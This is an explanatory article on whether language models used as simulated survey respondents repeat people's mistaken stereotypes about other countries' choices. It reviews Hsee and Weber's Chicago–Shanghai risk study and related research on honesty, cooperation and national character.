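# Do language models repeat people's mistaken predictions about the choices of other cultures?

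## Measured choices, predicted choices and simulated choices

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer survey questions in the role of a particular person. A researcher might tell a model that it is a twenty-year-old student in Shanghai, ask it to choose between 400 yuan for certain and a coin flip that pays 2,000 yuan on heads and nothing on tails, and record the answer. Pollsters, companies and social scientists now collect thousands of these answers, partly because real respondents are slow and expensive to reach.

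The recorded answer might match what students in Shanghai choose when given the offer, what outsiders believe those students choose, or neither. Actual choices and outsiders' predictions can be very different. In *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, Hsee and Weber (1999) found that Chinese students were more willing to gamble than American students, while both groups predicted the opposite. The difference matters for pluralistic alignment, the effort to design AI systems that represent or serve people whose values differ, because a system that relies on a popular misconception about what people in China want will act on that misconception instead of their actual preferences.

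### Choices, answers and guesses

A measured preference is what people in a country choose or answer when asked about themselves. A lay prediction is what ordinary people expect the members of a group to choose or answer. A simulated answer is what a language model produces when instructed to answer as a member of that group.

Measured and predicted choices differ in the question people face. "Would you take the coin flip?" asks for a first-order answer, which is about one's own choice or view. "Would most students in Shanghai take the coin flip?" asks for a second-order belief, which is about what other people choose or think. Someone can answer the first question honestly and still be very bad at answering the second. Lay predictions are second-order beliefs, and they can be about one's own culture, since people in Shanghai can also misjudge what others in Shanghai would choose.

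The coin flip pays either 2,000 yuan or nothing, so it pays 1,000 yuan on average. A student who takes 400 yuan for certain instead gives up 600 yuan of average winnings to avoid the uncertainty, and is therefore risk-averse. A student who turns down a certain 1,200 yuan for the same flip is risk-seeking. Hsee and Weber asked a series of such questions, raising the sure sum from 400 to 1,600 yuan, and measured each person's risk preference by the point at which they switched from the flip to the sure sum. They used "risk preference" to mean only this pattern of choices. They also wrote "more risk-seeking" where others would write "less risk-averse", so one group can be more risk-seeking than another even if most people in both prefer the safe option.

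Researchers usually measure moral preferences with ratings instead of gambles. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 93,198 people in 48 countries that covers six moral values: Care, Equality, Proportionality (people should get what they merit), Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Participants rated statements about these values from one to five, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. A statement similar to the Care items would be "It upsets me to see a stranger in pain". No rating of this statement is incorrect, but a model or a foreigner can incorrectly predict the average rating in a country such as Egypt or Japan.

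The national gap is the difference between two countries' average answers on one measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 students in Shanghai take the coin flip and 45 of every 100 in Chicago do. The measured gap is 15 points, with Shanghai ahead. A guess of 40 for Shanghai and 55 for Chicago is a reversal, because the predicted gap has the opposite sign. A guess of 80 for Shanghai and 40 for Chicago is an exaggeration, because the sign is right but the gap is too large. Flattening is an error that understates the variation within a group, as when all 100 simulated students in Shanghai take the flip even though 40 of every 100 real students would refuse it.

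The most relevant errors here are shared ones, where a model departs from measured preferences in the same way that lay predictions do. Let $M$ be the measured share in a country, $P$ the share people predict and $S$ the share among simulated answers. The human error is then $P - M$ and the model's error is $S - M$. If $M$ is 60% and $P$ is 40%, a model that gives 42% makes nearly the same error as people do. A model that gives 85% is also wrong, but the stereotype of cautious Chinese students can't explain its error, which is in the opposite direction.

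Most studies collect only measured and simulated choices, without asking people to predict the measured ones. These studies can show that a model is wrong about a country, but not whether people make the same mistake.

### How a language model becomes a respondent

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, describe a language model formally as a conditional probability distribution,

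$$p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}),$$

where each $x$ is a token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "Can you come", the word "home" gets a high probability and "bananas" a low one; after "Can you eat", it is the other way round. The program draws one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of text, more than 45 terabytes of it in the case of GPT-3, the model that Argyle and colleagues used. Developers of present-day chatbots then train the model further, often on human ratings of its answers.

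A persona prompt is an instruction that gives a language model the traits of the person it is to simulate. It works because every word in the prompt shifts the probabilities of the text that follows. A simulated respondent is a model given such a prompt, and a silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents that a researcher uses in place of a human sample or alongside one.

Researchers can have the model answer many times and count the answers, or they can look at the probabilities directly, as Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) did in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. If "the coin flip" has a probability of 0.3 as the next piece of text and "the sure sum" has 0.1, with the rest going to continuations that don't answer the question, the simulated chance of taking the flip is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 75%.

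This procedure derives probabilities from patterns in text, without asking anyone in Shanghai. Text about students in Shanghai includes both what they have written about themselves and what other people have written about them. A persona prompt is worded as a first-order question, but researchers have to check whether the answer resembles a first-order answer.

The best recent check suggests that simulated respondents often don't answer as the real people they are modeled on do. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) used two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, to simulate 14,000 real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, from their recorded traits. It compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The traits in the personas explained 19% of the spread in the real people's answers. In the simulated answers,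 the same traits explained a spread equal to 62% (Gemini) and 47% (GPT-5-mini) of the real people's total. The simulated answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer for people with the same profile, while the real people's answers correlated with that average at 0.44. The simulated answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular people they were modeled on.

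Suchecki and Florès conclude that a simulated respondent is more like a judge inferring an answer from a few cues than a person drawn at random from a group. On this view, a persona prompt asks for a person's own answer but gets something close to a prediction of that answer. They compared the simulated answers only with measured ones, so we can't tell whether the model shares human judges' misconceptions. Their personas were also detailed and included the person's stated values, whereas a prompt with little besides a nationality gives the model far fewer cues.

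### Three forms of the question

A researcher who wants to know about Shanghai can ask a model in at least three ways. The simplest is a persona prompt:

> You are a 20-year-old student living in Shanghai. You can have 400 yuan for sure, or flip a coin for 2,000 yuan or nothing. Which do you choose?

Or the researcher can drop the role and ask for an estimate:

> How would the average student in Shanghai answer this question: 400 yuan for sure, or a coin flip for 2,000 yuan or nothing?

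Or the prompt can ask about other people's guesses:

> Which would students in Chicago guess a student in Shanghai would choose, 400 yuan for sure or a coin flip that pays 2,000 yuan or nothing?

Answers to a persona prompt should be compared with measured preferences, preferably with their full distribution, because a researcher can build up a sample by varying the persona's age, sex and region. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* applies this method on a large scale with a virtual version of the Global Preference Survey, which covers six economic preferences, including risk-taking, across countries.

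The average-person prompt also targets measured preferences, but it asks for a single summary. Zewail and colleagues used it to have several of OpenAI's models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, estimate how the average person in each of the 48 countries would rate the moral statements. The answers depend on which country the prompt names, and on whether it names one at all. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told to answer as a "typical person", with no country named, gave answers in the Catholic European zone of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places societies by their answers to values surveys. This is one sign of a tilt towards WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), which are over-represented both in psychological research and in the text that models learn from. Naming a country only partly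 corrected the tilt, as the answers still fell short of that country's measured position.

The persona prompt and the average-person prompt can give very different results within one model. In an experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that had to give one answer per call chose option A in all 200 calls. Asked to describe the distribution of answers, the same model correctly gave 70% for A and 30% for B. So a silicon sample in which every student in Shanghai takes the sure sum doesn't prove that the model lacks better information about Shanghai, because the prompt may have failed to draw it out.

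The prompt about other people's guesses has a different benchmark, the lay prediction, so if people in Chicago are wrong about Shanghai, a good answer reproduces their mistake. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) deals with this kind of target, namely what the public believes about other people's support rather than the support itself. Predicting such beliefs accurately is harmless and even useful. It becomes a problem if a model gives the guess of people in Chicago when prompted for the choice of people in Shanghai.

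### Where silicon samples came from and who uses them

Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon sampling" in 2022. They took thousands of participants in American political surveys and turned each one's traits into a first-person backstory ("Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican"), which GPT-3 then continued. The method was meant to solve a particular problem. The people who write text on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so a model's unprompted answers lean towards whoever writes most. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, the overall share of votes is

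$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B),$$

and the researchers corrected $P(B)$ by taking the backstories from a nationally representative survey. The correction fixes who is in the sample. It does nothing for $P(V \mid B)$, how a person with a given backstory answers, which the model has to get right by itself. For comparisons between countries that is the whole difficulty: a perfectly balanced sample of simulated Chinese students is worthless if the model is mistaken about how Chinese students choose.

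Argyle and colleagues found evidence that GPT-3 did well on this term in American politics. In one test of stereotypes, they asked GPT-3 to simulate partisans and list four words describing supporters of each party. A simulated strong Republican described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. Human raters who saw a mixture of lists judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human. So one of the first things a silicon sample did convincingly was reproduce how one group sees another. That counts in the model's favour if the researcher wants to know how partisans see each other, but it isn't evidence that they see each other accurately.

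At about the same time, Aher and colleagues simulated behaviour in experiments instead of opinions in polls. They had models play the participants in four well-known studies, including the Milgram experiment on obedience, and varied little more than each participant's title and surname ("Ms. Olson"). The larger models reproduced the known findings in three of the four. The exception was a general-knowledge task, where most of the participants simulated by recent models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave exactly correct answers to obscure questions that real people can't answer, such as the melting point of aluminium. This departure from human answers is clearly the models' own error and does not come from human misconceptions.

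Companies have since begun selling silicon samples. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure on how many people trust their doctors and nurses, which turned out to come from people simulated by Aaru, a New York start-up. It also reports that political campaigns use such tools, that the pollster YouGov bought a synthetic-response company in 2024, and that its competitor Savanta now sells "Virtual Personas". Gallup is more cautious, and says it will not use its simulated respondents for its published population estimates. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) describes how Gallup and the company Simile built these respondents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's American panel. Simulations of particular people like these are often called "digital twins".

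How much accuracy these users need depends on what they do with the answers. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) distinguishes exploratory use, such as checking the wording of a question, from substitutive use, where simulated people replace a human sample, and predictive use, where someone forecasts how a population will respond to a policy or product. People often cite success in exploration as an argument for prediction, which requires much more accuracy. Results for substitution are mixed even in ordinary experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced effects in up to 83% of cases where the human samples had shown none.

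In the most recent large test on opinion polls, reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) found that synthetic surveys estimate American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The accompanying chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. These are the exaggeration and flattening described above, and Pew found them by comparing simulated answers with polls of real people. Americans are also known to have exaggerated pictures of each other, but showing that the two exaggerations match would require people's guesses about the same groups on the same questions.

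## What people predict wrongly about choices in other countries

The clearest case of a reversal is still Hsee and Weber's 1999 paper, in which the same students made their own choices and predicted other people's. Research on honesty, cooperation and personality has found other mistakes, though not all of them are reversals. These studies all compare people's predictions with measurements of people, and none involves a language model.

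### Chicago and Shanghai

Hsee and Weber gave a questionnaire to 99 students at the University of Chicago and 110 at Shanghai Chengjian University. It had three parts, in random order. One part asked for the student's own choices. The other two asked the student to predict the choices of someone in the United States and someone in mainland China, assuming each was like most college students there.

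Each part had four sets of seven questions. In one set, the person had won a lottery and chose between the coin flip for 2,000 and each of the seven sure sums. Another set divided all the stakes by twenty. The other two sets used the same sums as fines. In these, the person had broken a traffic rule and hurt somebody, and could either pay a fixed fine or flip a coin between a bigger fine and none. American students chose for themselves in dollars and Chinese students in yuan. The numbers were the same in both currencies because informal interviews suggested that students in both cities spent about 300 a month in their own currency. All the prizes and fines were imaginary.

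The score for each set runs from 1 to 8. A student who takes the sure sum in all seven questions scores 1, and one who always flips scores 8. A student who flips when the sure sum is 400, 600 or 800 but takes it from 1,000 upwards scores 4, because they switched at the fourth question. The flip is worth 1,000 on average, so someone who cared only about the average payoff would score 4 or 5. A score of 4.5 therefore marks risk neutrality. Hsee and Weber reversed the rule for fines, so a higher score always means more gambling.

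The table shows averages over the four sets. The two middle rows are simple averages of the published figures for each group of predictors.

| | American students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| Measured (own choices) | 3.41 | 4.23 |
| Predicted by American students | 4.19 | 3.65 |
| Predicted by Chinese students | 5.03 | 4.28 |
| Predicted by both groups | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Chinese students gambled more than American students in all four sets. The gap was widest for small lottery wins (5.08 against 3.91) and much narrower for small fines (3.80 against 3.59). But both groups predicted that the Americans would gamble more.

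The two groups made different errors. Chinese students were nearly right about other Chinese students, missing by less than 0.3 points in every set, but they overestimated Americans by more than 1.6 points. American students underestimated the Chinese by about 0.6 points and overestimated other Americans by almost 0.8. So the reversal comes more from overestimating how much risk Americans take than from underestimating how much the Chinese take. For fines, the evidence that Americans underestimated the Chinese is weak (p < 0.1, not significant at the usual 0.05 level).

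Both groups correctly predicted that people would gamble less on large wins than on small ones, and more on large fines than on small ones, although they were wrong about which country gambles more.

One weakness of the study is that it excluded many answers. Hsee and Weber left a student out of a set if the student's choices contradicted each other, for example if the student took a small sure sum but gambled against a larger one. In the students' own choices, this removed 11 to 20 of the 110 Chinese students from each set, but at most eight of the 99 Americans. The main test of the predictions included only students who answered consistently throughout, and its published statistics imply that there were only about 93 of them among the 209. The reversal among those 93 is strong (p < 0.001), and separate comparisons that included more students point the same way. Still, the excluded students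 may have found the questions confusing, and their predictions could have been different.

### Why both groups named the Americans

Hsee and Weber considered three explanations, each of which implies its own pattern of predictions.

The "risk-as-value" hypothesis assumes that people admire risk-taking and think they take more risks than others do. If they think the same of their compatriots, people in each country should predict that foreigners are more cautious. The American students did, but the Chinese students predicted the opposite. The hypothesis could still hold if Chinese students admire caution and credit themselves with it. Hsee and Weber objected that there was no evidence for this, and that people who prized caution so highly should have made more cautious choices themselves.

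The "risk-as-feelings" hypothesis comes from *A Fundamental Prediction Error* (Hsee and Weber, 1997). Students in the study predicted that others would be more risk-seeking than themselves, even when accurate predictions earned money. In one experiment, Hsee and Weber asked 159 students in a Chicago dining hall to predict the choices of other students in the country, other students on campus, or whoever was sitting closest to them. Students made the error when predicting for abstract others, but not for someone vivid, such as the person in the next seat. Hsee and Weber suggested that people refuse gambles out of dread and find it hard to imagine an abstract stranger feeling the same dread, so their predictions shift towards risk neutrality.

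Foreigners are presumably more abstract than compatriots, so on this account each nation should place foreigners closer to 4.5, the neutral point. But the American students placed the Chinese further from it (3.65) than other Americans (4.19). Hsee and Weber counted the Chinese predictions as consistent with the hypothesis, but that seems generous, because the Chinese students also placed Americans further from neutral (5.03) than their compatriots (4.28). The hypothesis may still explain why American students overestimated other Americans.

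The remaining hypothesis, that people rely on stereotypes, is the only one of the three that fits both groups' predictions. Westerns and sports coverage present Americans as adventurous, and neither American nor Chinese media usually present Chinese people that way. If people in both countries draw on these images, both groups should predict that Americans gamble more, as they did.

Hsee and Weber also found that Chinese students rated Americans as more risk-seeking than Americans rated each other, and that American students rated the Chinese as more cautious than the Chinese rated each other. They took this to mean that people rely more on stereotypes when predicting foreigners' choices, because they can think of a friend or classmate when predicting a compatriot's. But the Chinese students gave higher scores to both nations, so a general tendency to expect more risk-seeking would produce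 the same figures. Hsee and Weber also didn't measure the students' stereotypes directly. They favored the stereotype hypothesis because it held up better than two others, which is decent evidence but doesn't test the mechanism.

Hsee and Weber suggested that the stereotype of cautious Chinese people may once have been accurate but lagged behind social and economic change, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. If so, the students were relying on an outdated stereotype. The finding that contradicted it could now become outdated too, since the 1997 paper cites it as work from 1995, and the Shanghai students of that time are now middle-aged.

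### The cushion hypothesis

Like the students, Hsee and Weber had expected the Americans to take more risks. An earlier study had found Americans more likely than Taiwanese people to recommend a risky option, such as an insecure job with great prospects, and anthropologists had described market societies as more tolerant of risk than bureaucratic ones. Hsee and Weber therefore had to explain the choices they measured as well as the students' prediction.

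Hsee and Weber proposed the "cushion hypothesis". In a collectivist society, where people depend more on family and other close groups, someone who loses money can turn to relatives for help. The loss then does less damage, so a gamble that would be reckless for an American with few relatives to call on can be reasonable for a Chinese student with many. The hypothesis covers only material help within a family or close circle. Hsee and Weber thought people in collectivist societies might be less willing to help strangers than people in individualist societies.

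A family can replace lost money, but it can't do much about a bad grade or a medicine that fails. So the hypothesis predicts a national gap for financial risks and none for the others, whereas a misunderstanding about probabilities should affect all of them. Hsee and Weber tested this in a second study with 66 students from Ohio State University and 65 from Shanghai Jiaotong University. Each student made three choices in each of three situations:

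- a stock that returned 0% or 8%, or savings at a fixed 2%, 4% or 6%
- a provocative essay topic that would earn 60 or 100 points, or a conservative one that would earn exactly 70, 80 or 90
- a drug that would shorten a ten-day headache by 0 or 8 days, or one that would shorten it by exactly 2, 4 or 6 days

On a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 4, Chinese students scored 2.63 for investments and American students 2.26, a significant difference. The investment questions used percentages, so the exchange rate between dollars and yuan couldn't have caused the gap. For essays, the Chinese students scored 2.42 and the Americans 2.34, and both groups scored 2.36 for medicine.

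The students also counted the relatives they could ask for help. Chinese students could approach 6.47 people on average for money or material support, compared with 3.41 for Americans, while the numbers for emotional support were almost equal (3.38 and 3.26). When Hsee and Weber controlled for the number of financial helpers, that number was significantly related to investment choices, but nationality no longer was (its t-value fell from 2.97 to 1.76). This is consistent with the hypothesis, but it is a correlation in a sample of about 130 students, and nationality may still have an effect even though it was no longer significant.

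This second study did not include predictions, so nobody knows whether American and Chinese students would also misjudge each other on essays and medicine. If they expected Americans to take more risks there too, they would be making a different mistake, because the study found no difference in those areas. "The Chinese take more risks" is also too broad as a replacement for the stereotype, since the study found a difference only for money.

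### Perceived risk and later tests

Someone who pays a high price for a gamble may enjoy risk, or may simply see less of it. To separate the two, Weber and Hsee, in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception* (1998), used a standard model from finance:

$$\text{WTP}(X) = V(X) - b\,R(X)$$

Here WTP is the most a person would pay for an investment $X$, $V$ is its expected return, $R$ is how risky the person thinks it is, and $b$ is how much the person lowers that price for each unit of perceived risk. Two people who offer different prices for the same investment can differ in $R$, in $b$ or in both. The cushion hypothesis is about $R$, because family support makes the same gamble less dangerous.

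Students in China (85), the United States (86), Poland (81) and Germany (31) said how much they would pay for each of twelve imaginary investments and rated its risk from 0 to 100. One investment had a 79% chance of gaining $3,500, a 20% chance of losing $5,300 and a 1% chance of losing $16,000. The average expected value of the twelve was $682. Chinese students offered $487 on average, Polish students $352 and American students $320, so all three groups were risk-averse, the Chinese least. Chinese students also gave the lowest average risk rating (41.9), followed by the Poles (46.8), the Germans (47.4) and the Americans (52.2). This matches the order of the four countries from most to least collectivist, as the hypothesis predicts.

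Attitudes to perceived risk looked much more alike. Between 67% and 76% of the students in each country offered less for investments they thought riskier, and the differences between countries were not significant. Weber and Hsee concluded that the national gap comes mainly from differences in how risky people think the gambles are. But in their estimates, the average American student lowered their offer by more than twice as much per unit of perceived risk as the average Chinese student. That difference just missed significance, so attitudes may also play some part.

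An American predicting how a student in Shanghai would respond to a coin flip probably assumes the flip looks as dangerous to the student as it would to someone in Chicago, though no study has tested this. If the conclusion is right, that assumption may be a mistake about the student's circumstances as much as about Chinese character.

Hsee and Weber also had a rival explanation, the "opportunity hypothesis". As Chicago Booth reports it, Hsee compared the China of the 1990s to America during the Gold Rush, when many people got rich by taking great risks. A gap due to family support could last for generations, while one due to a boom should fade when the boom ends. In *Models and mosaics*, Weber and Hsee (1999) call a difference "cultural" only if it comes from stable social structures or long-standing values, not from passing economic conditions. As evidence for a lasting cause, they cite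 a comparison of proverbs in which the Chinese ones gave more risk-seeking advice than the American ones.

*Rice culture and the cushion hypothesis* (Chew, Ebstein and Lu, 2023) is a more recent test within one country, China. It relied on the theory that southern China became more interdependent than the wheat-growing north because rice farming requires neighbours to work together. If so, people born in rice provinces should take more financial risks. The researchers gave 1,213 Han Chinese students in Beijing a series of gambles for real money, and they earned 320 yuan on average. Students from provinces with more rice farming took more risks when the gamble offered a moderate chance of a gain. The effect was small overall. It was clear in three of the five tasks of this kind and weaker in the other two.

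Chew and colleagues found no significant effect for rare losses, where insurance by relatives ought to matter most. But the loss they tested was a 2% chance of losing 60 yuan, an amount people can cover without help from family. Their study supports the cushion hypothesis as an explanation of why people differ in risk-taking. It included no American participants and collected no predictions, so it isn't evidence for or against the reversal.

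The evidence that the reversal recurs comes mostly from one group of researchers. Li and Fang (2004) say in the full title of *Respondents in Asian Cultures (e.g., Chinese) are More Risk-Seeking and More Overconfident* that the two sides' predictions are "in total opposition" to the measured differences. Yu and Li (2006) report the same pattern across a series of studies, both for risk-taking and for overconfidence, the tendency to think one's answers are correct more often than they are. Li is an author of both papers, so they aren't independent confirmations.

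The pattern also doesn't hold across all of Asia. Li and Fang (2002) note in *Are Kiasuism and Singapore 21 Diametrically Opposed in Influencing Singaporeans’ Decision-Making?* that Singaporeans are about as overconfident as Americans, and less so than Indians, Taiwanese and mainland Chinese. People's predictions are separate from the actual difference in risk-taking between Chinese and American people, which larger surveys may or may not show.

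### Honesty in fifteen countries

Predictions about honesty are hard to score because people seldom admit to lying. Hugh-Jones (2016), in *Honesty, beliefs about honesty, and economic growth in 15 countries*, got around this with two experiments on 1,390 members of online survey panels. In one, participants flipped a coin at home and reported the result, with a payment of $3 or $5 for reporting heads. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the total gives liars away. Suppose a fraction $d$ of people will lie for the money. Half of all participants really flip heads, and a fraction $d$ of the other half report heads anyway, so the share reporting heads is

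$$h = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{d}{2}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d = 2h - 1.$$

Estimates of $d$ ranged from 3.4% in Great Britain to 70% in China. These figures are rough, since each country had only about 90 participants.

The other experiment was a music quiz in which participants earned money for a perfect score. They promised not to look up the answers, some of which hardly anyone knows. When 144 students took the quiz in a laboratory, where cheating was difficult, only two knew the year Debussy was born. High scores among people who took the quiz at home therefore suggested cheating.

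Each participant also guessed what percentage of people in one randomly chosen country had reported heads. Half of them could earn $2 for a guess within ten points of the truth. Fewer than one in four came that close, whether or not they were offered money. The guesses were essentially unrelated to the actual differences between countries, with only a slight correlation in the wrong direction.

The average guess was very close, however. Participants expected 66% of people to report heads, and 68% did. They knew roughly how much people lie for a few dollars, but had almost no idea in which countries people lie more.

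Participants' predictions were most extreme for Greece and Japan. They expected 72% of Greeks to report heads, the highest figure for any country, but about 63% did. They expected 58% of Japanese people to do so, the lowest figure, but about 81% did. The coin flip therefore suggests more dishonesty in Japan than in Greece, the opposite of what participants expected. The quiz results do fit the belief that Japanese people are unusually honest. Japan had the lowest average score, which suggests the least cheating, and Greece ranked in the middle, according to a press release from the University of East Anglia. Hugh-Jones suggests that Japanese participants may have seen the coin flip as gambling, most of which is illegal in Japan, and cared less about honesty in a setting that already seemed improper.

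The guesses also varied with the person guessing. People who had reported heads themselves expected about four points more heads from others. People also expected about five and a half points more heads in their own country than abroad, the opposite of what one might expect from national pride. Hugh-Jones suggests that people hear more news about dishonesty at home, but he couldn't test this with his data. Together, the factors he examined explain only about 4% of the variation in guesses.

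Pessimism about one's own country was sometimes justified. Chinese participants expected 86% of their compatriots to report heads, and about 85% did. Greek participants expected 90% of Greeks to do so, which was almost 30 percentage points too high. Each of these averages comes from only about 13 people, too few to conclude that Chinese people predict their compatriots' behavior better than Greeks do.

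Hugh-Jones also asked participants whether 15 questionable acts, such as making things up on a job application, could ever be justified. Their answers had almost no relation to cheating in the quiz. Someone could therefore correctly predict which acts people in a country say are justifiable and still misjudge how honestly they behave.

### Cooperation with strangers

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both refuse than if both cooperate. Players who meet only once can't build a reputation or take revenge, so a player who would like to cooperate has to guess what the other will do. In *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation*, Dorrough and Glöckner (2016) used this game to study how people judge foreigners. They recruited representative samples in six countries, and in some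 games the players knew only each other's nationality.

Participants had strong expectations about how cooperative each nationality would be, and these expectations were similar from country to country. They influenced whether participants cooperated more than any other factor did. But they correlated negatively with actual cooperation, so people tended to trust the wrong nationalities. As with Hsee and Weber's American and Chinese students, people from different countries agreed on mistaken predictions. Six countries are few for judging a correlation, but the samples were representative, so the results are a better guide to whole populations than Hsee and Weber's results from students.

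*In Wrong Anticipation* (Goerg, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) reports on a game played by 400 German, Israeli and Palestinian students, in which an investor decides how much money to send to someone in a foreign country. Investors in each country had their own standard for how much to send. Participants correctly anticipated their own country's standard, but some of their beliefs about the other countries were wrong.

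People can mispredict choices even in their own country. In a game played in 125 countries, 69% of participants gave up money for a joint donation to climate action, but participants expected only 47% of their compatriots to do so, according to The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026). People underestimated their compatriots in 124 of the 125 countries. They could misjudge the level of cooperation in this way and still correctly judge which countries cooperate more.

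### National character and moral values

The largest study of national stereotypes is about personality. *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Terracciano et al., 2005) asked 3,989 people to describe the typical member of their own culture, and compared these descriptions with average personality scores from people's ratings of themselves and of others they knew. People within a culture largely agreed on what its typical member was like, but their descriptions did not match the scores.

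*Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, a 2023 review, gives two examples of stereotypes that don't match ratings of actual people. Canadians' description of the typical Canadian is almost the opposite of Americans' description of the typical American, but when people in both countries rated someone they knew well from their own country, the average profiles were the same. Italians and foreigners alike believe that southern Italians are warm and easy-going and northern Italians cold and organized, but ratings of individuals show no difference between the two groups. A real difference might not show up in such ratings if Canadians compare their acquaintances with other Canadians and Americans compare theirs with other Americans. That possibility makes it harder to prove that no difference exists, but it isn't evidence for the stereotype.

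Moral stereotypes can be more accurate, at least about groups within a country. For *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Graham, Nosek and Haidt gave 2,212 Americans a questionnaire on moral values. Some answered for themselves, and others as they thought a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. In their own answers, liberals cared more about compassion and fairness, and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity. Participants predicted the direction of these differences correctly but overestimated their size. They exaggerated the views of their own side as well as the other's, and liberals were the least accurate about both groups.

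The study's design is unusually close to a persona prompt, because participants filled in a questionnaire in the role of a typical group member. But it covers only American liberals and conservatives, who hear a great deal about each other. People guessing the moral values of Egypt or Japan usually have much less information, so they might not get even the direction right.

### Reversals, exaggerations and other errors

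The table sorts the findings by the kind of error.

| Prediction | Study | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Americans take more financial risks than Chinese people | Hsee and Weber | Reversal |
| Some nationalities cooperate more than others | Dorrough and Glöckner | Tendency towards reversal across six countries |
| Some nationalities are more honest than others | Hugh-Jones | Plain inaccuracy: no reliable relation to behaviour |
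| Nations have distinct personalities | Terracciano and colleagues | Plain inaccuracy: descriptions don't match measured traits |
| American liberals and conservatives have different moral values | Graham, Nosek and Haidt | Exaggeration |
| Most of my compatriots won't cooperate | The Optimist Daily | Level too low, with no comparison between countries |

Reversals are not the usual result, though they attract the most attention. The studies of honesty and personality found no consistent pattern of reversal. The only clear case of exaggeration involves groups within one country. Hardly any studies have asked for predictions on a measure where nations are known to differ, so we can't yet say how often people exaggerate real differences between nations.

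Lay predictions are accurate in several cases where people can learn the answer in their own country. The American and Chinese students correctly predicted how the size of the stakes would affect gambling, and Hugh-Jones's participants were close on how many people lie overall. Both are facts about people in general. Nearly everyone also knows many men and women, and gender stereotypes about personality correspond to measured differences, according to the review of personality and culture.

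People can also be right about distant countries when the facts are public. In *Perceptions of national wealth and skill influence pay expectations*, participants rated the wealth of six world regions, and the order of their ratings nearly matched the order by income per person. They rated Western countries and the Gulf states highest and sub-Saharan Africa lowest. The only pair in the wrong order, Southeast Asia and the Arab countries outside the Gulf, had almost identical ratings. News reports often mention which countries are rich, but seldom how many people there would choose a sure payment of 400 yuan over a coin flip.

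## Which measurements count as a country's preferences

Hsee and Weber could call the students' predictions wrong because they had also recorded what students in Chicago and Shanghai chose. The same predictions might have been right if preferences had been measured differently. Researchers measure a country's attitude to risk by asking people how willing they are to take risks, or by offering them gambles that are either imaginary or for real money. They measure moral preferences with dilemmas and questionnaires. Each method has weaknesses, and a small gap between two countries can depend on which method the researcher picks.

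### The Global Preference Survey

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presented the Global Preference Survey, which covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries. The polling company Gallup interviewed a representative sample in each country in 2012, including 2,574 people in China and 1,072 in the United States. Some researchers now give the survey to simulated respondents.

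Two of the questions are about risk. In one, people rate how willing they are to take risks in general, from 0 to 10. In the other, they choose five times between a sure payment and a draw with an equal chance of a larger sum or nothing. In the euro version, the larger sum is 300 euros and the first sure payment is 160 euros. The next sure payment is 240 euros for people who took the draw and 80 euros for people who took the sure payment. Each answer halves the remaining range, a method known as a staircase.

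Suppose someone chooses the draw over a sure 160 euros, a sure 240 over the draw, the draw over a sure 200, a sure 220 over the draw, and finally the draw over a sure 210. The draw is worth between 210 and 220 euros to them, which puts them on step 22 of 32. The draw pays 150 euros on average, so someone who cares only about the average payoff ends on step 15 or 16, and anyone on a higher step is risk-seeking.

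To choose the questions, Falk and colleagues had 409 German undergraduates gamble for real money and also answer a long list of possible survey questions. They kept the questions that together best predicted the paid choices, and used a regression to decide how much each should count:

$$\text{Risk taking} = 0.473 \, z_{\text{staircase}} + 0.527 \, z_{\text{self-rating}}$$

Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations a person's answer lies above or below the average of all respondents worldwide. A person with a positive score is therefore more willing to take risks than the average respondent, but isn't necessarily risk-seeking in Hsee and Weber's sense, which depends on the gamble's average payoff.

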